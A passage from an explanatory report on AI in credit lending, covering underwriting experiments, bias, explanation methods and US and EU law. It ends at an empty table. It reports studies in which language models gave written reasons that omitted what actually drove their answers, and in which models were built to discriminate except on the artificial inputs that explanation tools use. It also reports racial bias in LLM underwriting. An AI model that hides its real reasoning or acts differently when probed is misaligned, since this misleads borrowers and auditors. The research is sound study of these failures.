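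Business Quarter reports that some institutions have also restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. Before accepting an agent's instruction, a bank needs to know which system sent it, which customer the system represents and what that customer has authorised it to do. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank may not be able to tell it from a thief. Banks may also have a commercial motive. An agent that moved a customer's savings whenever a rival offered a better rate would help the customer but cost the bank money, so outsiders would find it hard to tell how far a restriction was motivated by security concerns.

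## Does AI judge borrowers better than people do?

In the best experiment, software chose and priced loans better than human underwriters, the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms. But that experiment covered years without a recession, and evidence from the pandemic mostly favours people. People can also improve on a good model, mainly when they have information about the borrower that the model lacks. When predictions improve, lenders charge some borrowers more or reject them more often.

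### A randomised test on car loans

In 2013 an American car-loan company began randomly assigning each application to either a human underwriter or software that could underwrite the loan on its own. It received about two million applications from about 4,000 dealerships and ended up with 140,000 loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares the results. For every $10,000 the company invested, the human underwriters' loans made a profit of about $2,640 and the software's about $2,910. The default rate on the software's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, at about 22%. The software also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying higher rates.

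Online lenders and traditional banks attract different customers, which makes their results hard to compare. This test avoided that problem by randomly assigning applications within one company, so both groups had the same mix.

Part of the software's advantage came from how the company paid its underwriters. They earned a monthly commission and bid against three to ten other lenders for each loan, according to an early draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2020). This gave them a reason to offer low rates to risky borrowers. The company restricted high-risk loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters approved a cluster of risky loans just under that limit. In that range, the three-year default rate was 8 percentage points lower for the software's loans than for the underwriters' loans. A lender could probably get some of this gain by changing its commissions,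 without buying software.

In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the human underwriters' results got much worse while the software's stayed fairly steady. This weakens the common argument that lenders should automate simple loans and leave complex ones to people.

The company's customers were mostly people with poor credit, who paid about 19% interest on average. Its underwriters worked from applications sent in by dealers, so they had little chance to use the kind of local knowledge a bank manager gains from knowing a customer for years. The study also covers only loans the company won at auction. Since the price affects which loans a lender wins, the two sets of borrowers may have differed slightly even though the applications were random. The most important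 limit is that the records end in July 2019, after six years of economic growth.

### What happened in the pandemic

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines loans for new cars made between 2018 and 2022 by the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. Both lenders used software for some applications and people for others, and the share handled by software jumped at certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers who score 719 and 721 are almost the same, but software was noticeably more likely to handle the application of the borrower with 721. The paper compares about 180,000 loans near these cut-offs, which comes close to a randomized experiment.

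Khoei found no real difference in defaults between automated and human underwriting before the pandemic. After it began, automated loans became 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year, 9.1 points within two years and 14.3 points within three.

These figures look odd beside the sample's overall three-year default rate of only 2.7%. Crossing a cut-off changed who handled the loan in only about one case in twelve, so a difference of roughly one percentage point in defaults at the cut-offs becomes an estimate of 14 points for the loans whose handling changed. This scaling also magnifies any error, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

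A second comparison found a smaller difference. At lenders that had automated all their underwriting, the three-year default rate rose 2.6 percentage points more than at lenders that also used people. The extra defaults were concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. This comparison covers far more of the market, but the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways that affected defaults during the pandemic.

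Khoei's explanation is that human underwriters adapted and the software did not. After the pandemic began, underwriters approved smaller and shorter loans than the software did. Government aid and payment holidays had temporarily raised credit scores, so a score of 700 no longer indicated the same credit risk as it had in the training data. Khoei suggests that underwriters recognized the scores were inflated and expected layoffs in the worst-hit industries, though she infers this from the loan terms and did not observe their reasoning. Lenders raised interest rates on automated loans, which may also have pushed some borrowers into default.

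Lenders that still had underwriters cut the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points, because existing staff were busy and the lenders could not train new ones quickly. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to take over any of the decisions.

The gap narrowed for loans made later, probably because lenders retrained their models on data from the pandemic. Some of those loans were made in 2022, when US interest rates were rising quickly, and Khoei does not separate the effect of higher rates from the effect of the pandemic.

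Online lenders to small businesses reacted differently. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) uses daily records from a platform that connects small firms with such lenders. In March 2020 applications more than doubled, and the applicants' credit quality improved. Yet by the end of the month loan offers had fallen to less than a tenth of their peak and many lenders had left the platform, while traditional banks kept lending. Until the online lenders stopped, they had barely adjusted their terms to how badly the pandemic was likely to hit each applicant.

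Stopping was sensible for a lender that no longer trusted its model, but it meant that credit disappeared just when small firms most needed it.

Some evidence from the pandemic favors automation. Khoei cites research finding that it helped mortgage lenders handle a surge in applications that strained their loan officers. The pandemic was also an unusual downturn, because the government supported people's incomes and modern data contained no precedent for it. A model trained on loans from 2008 might do better in a recession like that one.

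Lenders can also build models that respond to economic news. That addresses the problem Khoei describes, but these models can overreact, as Upstart's did in 2025.

### When people can overrule the model

Many lenders let staff change a model's recommendation. Whether this helps depends largely on what the staff know.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 companies that sold goods on credit and used a neural network's scores to help set each customer's credit limit. Half of the companies, chosen at random, got a slider that let them move the recommended limit up or down. Customers of the companies with the slider went on to pay more reliably than customers of the others, but all of the improvement came from private firms with no published accounts and no social media presence.

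When several sellers competed for a customer, the companies with the slider took on worse risks but won more orders. They may have wanted this trade-off, since sellers care about sales as well as unpaid bills, and the model predicted only unpaid bills. The experiment was short and concerned invoices, so its results may not apply to bank loans. One author sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

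A Chinese lender to small businesses relied entirely on AI for loan decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought people back after regulators capped interest rates. Under the cap, the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, so the model refused too many applicants for the business to grow. Loan officers now interview each applicant for about half an hour and make the final decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

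On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the money lent, although the changes improved on the AI's terms in 52% of cases. The officers did better when they recorded facts the model lacked, such as whether family members would support the borrower or why the borrower was facing a lawsuit. They did worse when they had personal connections to the people involved or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse late on Fridays and in the half-hour before dinner. In July 2024 the company began explicitly judging officers on defaults as well as on how much they lent. After that, personal connections harmed their decisions less, but tiredness and complicated cases harmed them more.

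Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned, because the company never made loans on those terms. Their sample also leaves out applicants the officers refused, so it can't show how many bad loans the officers avoided.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) offers more favourable evidence for teamwork. In its field experiment, people and an algorithm together made better lending decisions than either did alone. Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gain came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. Reviewers chose their corrections best when the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation seemed to contradict each other. Many of the corrections approved good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused. Reviewers who disagreed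 with the algorithm too often made the decisions worse.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a related experiment at an Asian microloan company. People's decisions led to fewer defaults than the machine's only when people had both extensive information about the applicant and an explanation of the machine's reasoning. The two studies share two authors and have similar designs, so they may not count as independent confirmation.

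LendingClub picks some borrowers at random for checks, which lets staff review the algorithm's pricing. *Second Opinions* reports that these borrowers received higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. The size of the staff's adjustment helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's prediction, so the staff had picked up information about risk that the algorithm missed.

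How a lender presents a model's output also affects how well people use it. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan professionals to judge simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI prediction, some saw a numerical score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold. With the threshold set at 50%, people who saw the yes-or-no signal were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They were also 4 points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the full score. The simpler signal worked better because people often misjudged how much weight to give the score.

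Even so, the yes-or-no group closed only 40% of the gap between the full-score group and the best achievable result. In this experiment, the professionals got no useful information from the applications beyond what the score already captured, so following the score would have beaten every group. A lender that pays a human reviewer but gives that person no new information may get worse decisions.

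### Borrowers with little credit history

The missing information is often about people who have borrowed little. Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) examines how the quality of credit scores affects who can borrow. A score is noisy if it only roughly indicates a person's true risk, and a short credit history produces a noisy score.

Suppose applicants in one town have an average default risk of 16%, but two of them each have a true risk of 5%. One has repaid loans and cards for ten years, so the lender's estimate for her is close to 5%. Her neighbour has had one card for eight months. With so little data, the lender's best estimate for the neighbour stays nearer the town's average, at perhaps 13%. The lender in the earlier $10,000 example broke even at a default risk of 11.1%, so it would approve the first applicant and refuse her neighbour.

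A more sophisticated model can't help the neighbour much because her file lacks the information it needs, but new data might. *Invisible Primes*, a study of a large American online lender, found that the lender approved 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models would reject, and offered them lower rates. The lender's model also used details such as education and employment. These extra data accounted for most of the benefit to reliable borrowers with short credit histories, while the more advanced model helped more when borrowers had fuller credit records.

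The comparison is with another model, not with a loan officer, who might also have noticed a good degree and a steady job. Don Carmichael, a co-author, worked for Upstart, according to his slides with Di Maggio and Ratnadiwakara. But other researchers got a similar result in Mexico. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues found in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* that purchases through a delivery app helped predict which people with no credit history would repay.

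AI may also help banks lend to businesses far from their branches. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, which uses a Census Bureau survey, found that banks that used AI more had fewer defaults among distant borrowers and charged them less. The effect on distant lending was stronger in poorer areas and in places with fewer banks.

### Who gains from better prediction

Some people hope that automated lending will avoid loan officers' prejudices, and early research gave this some support. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises a study of American mortgages, which found that lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable white ones. Algorithmic lenders showed no such difference in rejections, but they still charged minority borrowers more.

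Later work with better data found less bias in human decisions too. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential records that included credit scores and other details missing from some earlier studies. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Most of the difference disappeared in comparisons of applicants with similar credit scores, debts and other risk factors. The unexplained gap was about 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 in a well-known study of the early 1990s. Differences in risk that the researchers could not see account for at least part of the 2-point gap.

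Their data also show the limits of a "colour-blind" algorithm. Most American mortgage lenders run applications through automated systems that cannot use race or neighbourhood. These systems still recommended approval for Black and Hispanic applicants less often, because those applicants had lower credit scores and more debt on average. Bhutta and colleagues point out that such differences can result from discrimination, for example in the job market. An algorithm that treats identical applications the same way can therefore still pass on the effects of discrimination that happened elsewhere.

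More powerful models can widen the differences in what people pay. Suppose a simple model estimates a 10% risk of default for each of 100 white and 100 Black borrowers, so all pay the same interest rate. A better model estimates the risk at 7% for 60 of the white borrowers and 14.5% for the other 40. For the Black borrowers, it estimates 7% for 40 and 12% for the other 60. Both groups still average 10%, and every estimate is more accurate. But if the lender sets rates by these estimates, 60 white borrowers but only 40 Black borrowers get a cheaper loan.

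*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional default models with machine learning on real American mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from the newer method. According to a summary of the study, lenders using machine learning would probably approve more people in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. A flexible model might produce these differences by finding real patterns of risk or by inferring a borrower's race from other characteristics, and deleting race from the data does not prevent either.

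### The price of correcting a model

Lenders can correct a model for unequal approval rates, but it loses some accuracy. Alcarva measured how much accuracy was lost on the 20,000 applications to a Southern European lender described earlier. He divided the approval rate for a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group by the rate for other applicants, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal approval rates. The table converts each ratio into approvals per 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group, assuming that the lender approves 60 of every 100 other applicants. A higher AUC means that the model ranks borrowers by risk more accurately.

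| Model | AUC | Approval ratio | Approvals per 100 in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | 35 |
| Model corrected by adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 | 50 |

The neural network was better than the simple model at finding defaulters, but it also approved fewer people from the disadvantaged group. Among applicants who did not default, even the simple model's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group, a gap that differences in risk don't explain. Neither model used sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity.

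Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. The corrected model lost nearly half of the neural network's gain in AUC, but it still beat logistic regression on accuracy and equality. Reweighing, a simpler method that gives some past loans more influence during training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011.

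So this lender could have a fair model by giving up only a little accuracy. These results come from a single company, and other lenders might have to give up more accuracy. Equal approval rates are also only one definition of fairness. If the groups' true default rates differ, raising approvals in one of them could mean lending to people who can't repay, and default harms borrowers as well as lenders.

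### Language models given identical applications

Researchers can test a language model for racial bias more directly than they can test a loan officer, by giving it the same application many times and changing only the applicant's race. Bowen, Stein and colleagues did this with real loan applications in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them more, especially when the applicant had a low credit score or the loan was risky.

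*Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, a later set of slides by the same team (Bowen, Price and colleagues), reports an approval gap of 8.5 percentage points. Being Black reduced an applicant's chance of approval as much as losing 120 points from a credit score. The interest rates the models suggested were also 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. On a $300,000 mortgage, that would add about $1,050 in interest in the first year.

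Telling a model to make unbiased decisions worked surprisingly well, according to the 2024 study. That is encouraging, but it also means a small change in wording can alter who gets a loan, so a bank would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its instructions or its model. Banks that use language models to draft credit memos would need to test the memos as well as the approvals. A biased model could describe the same uneven income as "seasonal" for one applicant and "unstable" for another, and a human credit manager could then make an unfair decision based on that description.

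## Can a refused borrower find out why?

A refused applicant gets a letter with a few reasons in it, but she never sees the credit memo that called her income "unstable". American and European law both entitle her to reasons of some kind. A lender that uses a scorecard can read them from the points, but one that uses a boosted tree model or a neural network needs separate software to work them out. Its output can be arithmetically correct and still give her a poor idea of why the lender refused her or what she should change.

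In 2018, Pedreschi and Giannotti wrote in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* that there was still no practical, widely applicable way to explain such models. The usual methods today are feature attribution and counterfactual explanation.

### Dividing a prediction among its causes

Feature attribution splits a model's prediction among the applicant's characteristics. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among players who had cooperated. In lending, each characteristic counts as a player, and the method divides up the difference between the applicant's predicted probability of default and a baseline.

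Suppose the baseline is 6%. The plumber has high debts and a short credit history. The model gives 9% for someone with high debts who is otherwise typical, 8% for someone with only a short history, and 16% for someone with both. Debt alone adds 3 points and history alone adds 2, which leaves 5 points that appear only when the two are combined. The method divides those 5 points by adding the characteristics one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the points each one adds.

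| Order | Points credited to debt | Points credited to history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 3 (from 6% to 9%) | 7 (from 9% to 16%) |
| History first | 8 (from 8% to 16%) | 2 (from 6% to 8%) |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The averages sum to the full 10-point rise, and the letter would list debt first. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when it knows only the characteristics in the set *S*, the share of characteristic *i* is

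φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *n* is the number of characteristics and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the characteristics in *S* come before *i*. Twenty characteristics have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so the software usually samples some of them, or takes a shortcut that works for tree models.

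Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of conditions for fair division, such as equal shares for players who contribute equally. Meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee that a borrower can learn from the shares what to do.

### Finding a change that would have led to approval

A counterfactual explanation describes a different application that the lender would have approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The software searches for an altered application *x*′ that

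minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′) while keeping *p*(*x*′) ≤ *c*,

where *x* is the real application, *d* measures how much has changed, *p* is the probability of default and *c* is the cut-off.

The lender in the earlier $10,000 example refused anyone above 11.1%, so it would refuse the plumber at 16%. It would have accepted her with ordinary debts, which would have put her at 8%, or with a longer history, which would have put her at 9%. She could not have learned this from the Shapley values. Subtracting the 4.5 points credited to her history leaves 11.5%, still above the cut-off, so she might wrongly conclude that a longer history would not have been enough. A longer history would have removed all the extra risk that the model adds for the combination of her debts and her short history.

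The lender still has to decide which change counts as smallest. Paying off $4,000 and waiting fourteen months might both get the borrower approved, but the software can rank them only if someone has decided how many dollars of debt equal a month of credit history.

### Why a correct answer can mislead

The main reason for refusal can change with the baseline, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the software compares the plumber with other people who have short credit histories, it starts from 8% and attributes the whole 8-point rise to her debt. If it compares her with other heavily indebted people, it starts from 9% and attributes the whole 7-point rise to her short history. The official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule on refusal notices, allows a lender using a scorecard to compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or with people who only just passed.

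Characteristics that rise and fall together cause another problem. Suppose the lender replaces its single debt measure with two, total debt and monthly repayments, and the 5.5 points split evenly between them. Each then gets 2.75 points, and credit history, with 4.5, moves to the top of the list. To calculate the effect of high debts alone, the software must also give the plumber somebody else's credit history. If it picks one at random, it may create an impossible applicant, such as a 23-year-old with twenty years of repayments, and the model's prediction for such a person is a guess. If it picks only from people who resemble her, it can credit a characteristic that the model doesn't use, because that characteristic tends to accompany one that the model does use.

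Attribution methods also often disagree about which characteristics matter most. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found this when comparing six methods on several datasets, including one of German credit applicants. The practitioners it surveyed had no principled way to choose between the methods.

A dishonest lender could exploit the invented applicants. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but not when the input looked artificial. Two popular explanation tools, which rely on artificial inputs, failed to show the discrimination. An honest lender can also miss an important characteristic. In Law360's *3 Ways to Limit Risks of Black Box AI in Financial Services*, the law firm Orrick suggests looking for inputs that rarely or never appear in the explanations,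 and finding out whether they have no influence or the method is failing to detect their influence.

Even a good explanation describes how the model predicts repayment, which may differ from what makes people repay. The plumber could pay off her credit card by borrowing from her brother. Her recorded debt would fall and the model would approve her, but she would owe just as much as before. Signing a long maintenance contract would make her more likely to repay, but it might have no effect on the decision if the model has no data about contracts.

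### How well the tools work on credit models

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre in Washington, and researchers at Stanford tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. They reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) that some tools reliably identified characteristics that were driving a model's predictions, but quality varied and no tool was best for every model and purpose. A lender therefore can't assume that a well-known tool will work on its model. It can test a tool by changing the characteristics the tool names and checking that the prediction moves more than when it changes others chosen at random.

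Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) considers what a regulator should ask of such tools. In its theoretical model, a lender's interests differ somewhat from the regulator's, and the regulator can learn only a limited amount about the lender's algorithm. The regulator gains less from a summary of the algorithm's average behavior, which may hide the harm, than from a tool aimed at the specific problem it fears, such as a racial gap in approvals. In the paper's test on American consumer credit data, complex models checked with targeted tools did better for both the lender and the regulator than models simple enough to be fully transparent.

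### The case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders should use models people can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. She also thinks the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is usually small when the data consist of meaningful columns such as income and missed payments. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black-box model of loan repayment and explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

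The loss of accuracy from using a readable model was larger at the Southern European lender that Alcarva studied, but his readable model was logistic regression, the simplest kind. Readable models that use a separate curve for each characteristic may lose less accuracy.

Accuracy matters to borrowers as well as lenders. FinRegLab (2026) argues that machine learning reduces both mistaken refusals and loans to people who can't repay. A creditworthy applicant would probably care more about being approved than about understanding the decision. So whether to use a readable model depends on how much accuracy the lender would lose, which it doesn't know if it has never built a good one.

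### When a language model gives its own reasons

A bank that uses a language model to draft a credit memo can ask the model why it recommended refusal. The reply will be fluent, but it may not describe what produced the recommendation.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave other reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old and neither test involved lending, so a bank would have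 to measure how reliable its own model's explanations are on its own applications.

If an applicant's race influences a model's recommendation, the model's explanation may well cite a respectable reason instead, such as uneven income. Changing the race in the file and running the model again, as Bowen and colleagues did, is a much better test than asking the model to explain its recommendation.

### Reasons for refusal in American law

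The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers business as well as consumer credit (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*), so it applies to the plumber's van loan. If a lender refuses her, the act and Regulation B entitle her to the specific, principal reasons. Peter Idziak, a mortgage lawyer, says in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) that a lender can't just write "The AI said so."

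The reasons a lender gives can still be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help the borrower. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, and does not have to tell the borrower how close she came to approval or what would have changed the decision.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, issued circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. In the first, it rejected complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision. PYMNTS reported that Rohit Chopra, the agency's director at the time, argued that applicants have the same right to a specific explanation even if a company uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. In the second, the agency told lenders not to pick a reason from the standard checklist unless it was the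 real one. eMarketer's *CFPB says AI is not an excuse for vague or unclear explanations* gives the example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit line because of her "purchasing history". The lender would have to tell her which purchases or shops had counted against her.

The bureau has since rescinded this guidance. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, pointed out to members of Congress that the rescission did not change the statute, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. Some had failed to do so even while the guidance was in force. According to Better Markets, the bureau's report on its winter 2025 examinations described institutions that could not give the legally required explanation for refusals produced by AI scoring models.

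An applicant may have further rights, depending on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history. If the history came in a consumer report that contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied the report. The applicant can then ask that company for her file and dispute any mistakes. Her rights are different if the lender got the same history another way.

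The bureau has also changed Regulation B. It proposed the changes in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Since 21 July 2026 the regulation has no longer recognised disparate impact, which is liability for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others without good justification. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the act. Disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and a growing number of state laws, according to Consumer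 Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*.

Refused borrowers still have a right to reasons after these changes, but that right can't replace a disparate-impact claim. The plumber can't use a letter explaining one refusal to find out how the lender treats thousands of other applicants.

Congress may loosen the rules further. In September 2026, nine civil rights and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders objecting to part of a cryptocurrency bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act. They warned that the provision, as drafted, would let firms running AI test projects obtain sweeping exemptions from existing law (Common Cause and others, 2026).

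### What the states are adding

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general used existing law to reach a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. According to Better Markets, Earnest's underwriting model used the default rates of former students from each applicant's college, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges, including some with strong credit scores. The settlement doesn't establish how a court would rule on a similar model. One refused graduate probably couldn't have built the case alone, because the evidence lay in the pattern of results across applicants.

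Colorado's new rules for automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They replace a 2024 law that would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Under the new rules, a lender must tell customers when it uses such a system and describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days of a refusal, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Customers can see the personal data the system used, correct factual errors and ask for human review.

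The right of correction covers only facts. The plumber could correct a record that still showed a debt she had repaid, but could not demand a change to the score itself, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). The lender has to offer human review only where it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to reverse the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output.

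Samayoa (2026), in *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it*, objects that describing an AI system's role is different from explaining its reasoning. He is right about the wording, since a lender could truthfully write that "an automated system scored your application and we relied on the score". But loan customers are also entitled to the federal statement of reasons, and a lender can put both in one notice.

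Enforcement is likely to be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the office generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation. A lawsuit over the law's 2024 version may delay enforcement past January.

### Rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes entirely by itself and that seriously affect a person. A lender can let software decide if, for example, the decision is necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly agreed. The applicant can then give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A separate article entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

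For years, lenders and credit bureaus could each say the other was responsible for a refusal, because the bureau only supplied a score and a person at the bank formally made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed most of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still covers cases where a bank employee routinely clicks "refuse" below a certain score.

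In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that she won the right to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company could not satisfy this by handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

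The AI Act adds duties for the lender and the developer. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders will have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and tell applicants that they use it. A refused applicant will be able to ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right. These provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

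Consumer borrowers don't have to wait that long for human review. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles them to an explanation and a human reassessment when a lender uses automated processing to judge whether they can repay. The directive doesn't cover business loans, so the plumber would have to rely on the GDPR.

### The campaign for a guaranteed explanation

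In November 2026 Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also criticised new OCC guidance for leaving banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. In its August submission to Congress, it had proposed that lenders be required to show, before using a model, that it can produce specific and accurate reasons.

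Shapley software will produce a ranked list of reasons for any model's output, whether the model is a neural network, a scorecard or a random-number generator. A guarantee of reasons would therefore be meaningful only if regulators also set a test of their accuracy, covering matters such as the choice of baseline and how lenders treat overlapping characteristics. Better Markets asks for accuracy but doesn't specify a test.

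The case for audits is stronger, because an auditor can find problems that a refusal letter would not reveal. Better Markets cites the law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's lending model and found "statistically and practically significant" differences in approval rates for Black applicants. Upstart declined to adopt an alternative model that would have reduced them. An audit can expose a problem, but fixing it requires someone with the power to act on the result.

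Lenders' advisers have mostly objected to human review. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, written by lawyers who represent financial companies, calls Colorado's review requirement commercially unworkable and bad for fair lending. The fair-lending objection deserves attention, because a reviewer who can overrule a consistent model can bring back the inconsistency that the model removed. The objection is weaker against explanations and audits, which don't give a reviewer the power to overrule the model. FinRegLab's argument about accuracy gives lenders a better objection to those, because a rule strict enough to exclude complex models could also exclude some of the people those models would have approved.

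### What the borrower gets and what the bank gets

A refused borrower benefits most from an explanation when the lender relied on wrong information. If the plumber's letter cites high debts but she knows she paid off a $9,000 card in March, she can have the record corrected and apply again. If the information is right, the letter may still suggest something to work on, though a counterfactual would be more useful than a ranked list.

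She can't use the explanation to judge the model. According to SmarterArticles, three German researchers showed mathematically in a 2026 paper that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. In the plumber's case, the 5.5 and 4.5 points divide up the rise to the model's prediction of 16%, so they would be the same even if her true risk were 8%.

The bank gets much more from the same software than the borrower does, because it can run it on every application and compare the results with what borrowers later repaid. If "time at address" suddenly becomes the main reason for thousands of refusals, staff can check whether a data supplier has changed its format. The bank also gets a document to show its examiners. A Polish legal scholar cited by SmarterArticles calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". That is a fair description of a letter with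 four accurate phrases that its reader cannot test, but it is too harsh when a borrower finds a mistake in her file. She cannot tell from her own records whether the model misjudges people like her, because that would require the records of thousands of applicants.

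## What happens when many firms rely on the same models?

If one lender's model misjudges the plumber, she can apply to another lender, but that helps only if the second lender's model makes different mistakes. In a monoculture, many firms depend on the same or closely similar models, data or suppliers. Lenders then tend to misjudge the same borrowers at the same time, and having more lenders does little to correct the errors. Laboratory tests show that different AI models often make the same mistakes, but it is still unknown how similar the systems inside banks and trading firms are.

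### Why shared mistakes do not cancel

Suppose *N* lenders each estimate the default risk of small building firms, and a typical lender's estimate is off by *s*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two lenders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Then

variance of the average error = *s*² × ((1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*).

The square root of this is the typical size of the average error. Adding lenders shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves the second unchanged.

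| Number of lenders | Typical average error if *r* = 0 | Typical average error if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
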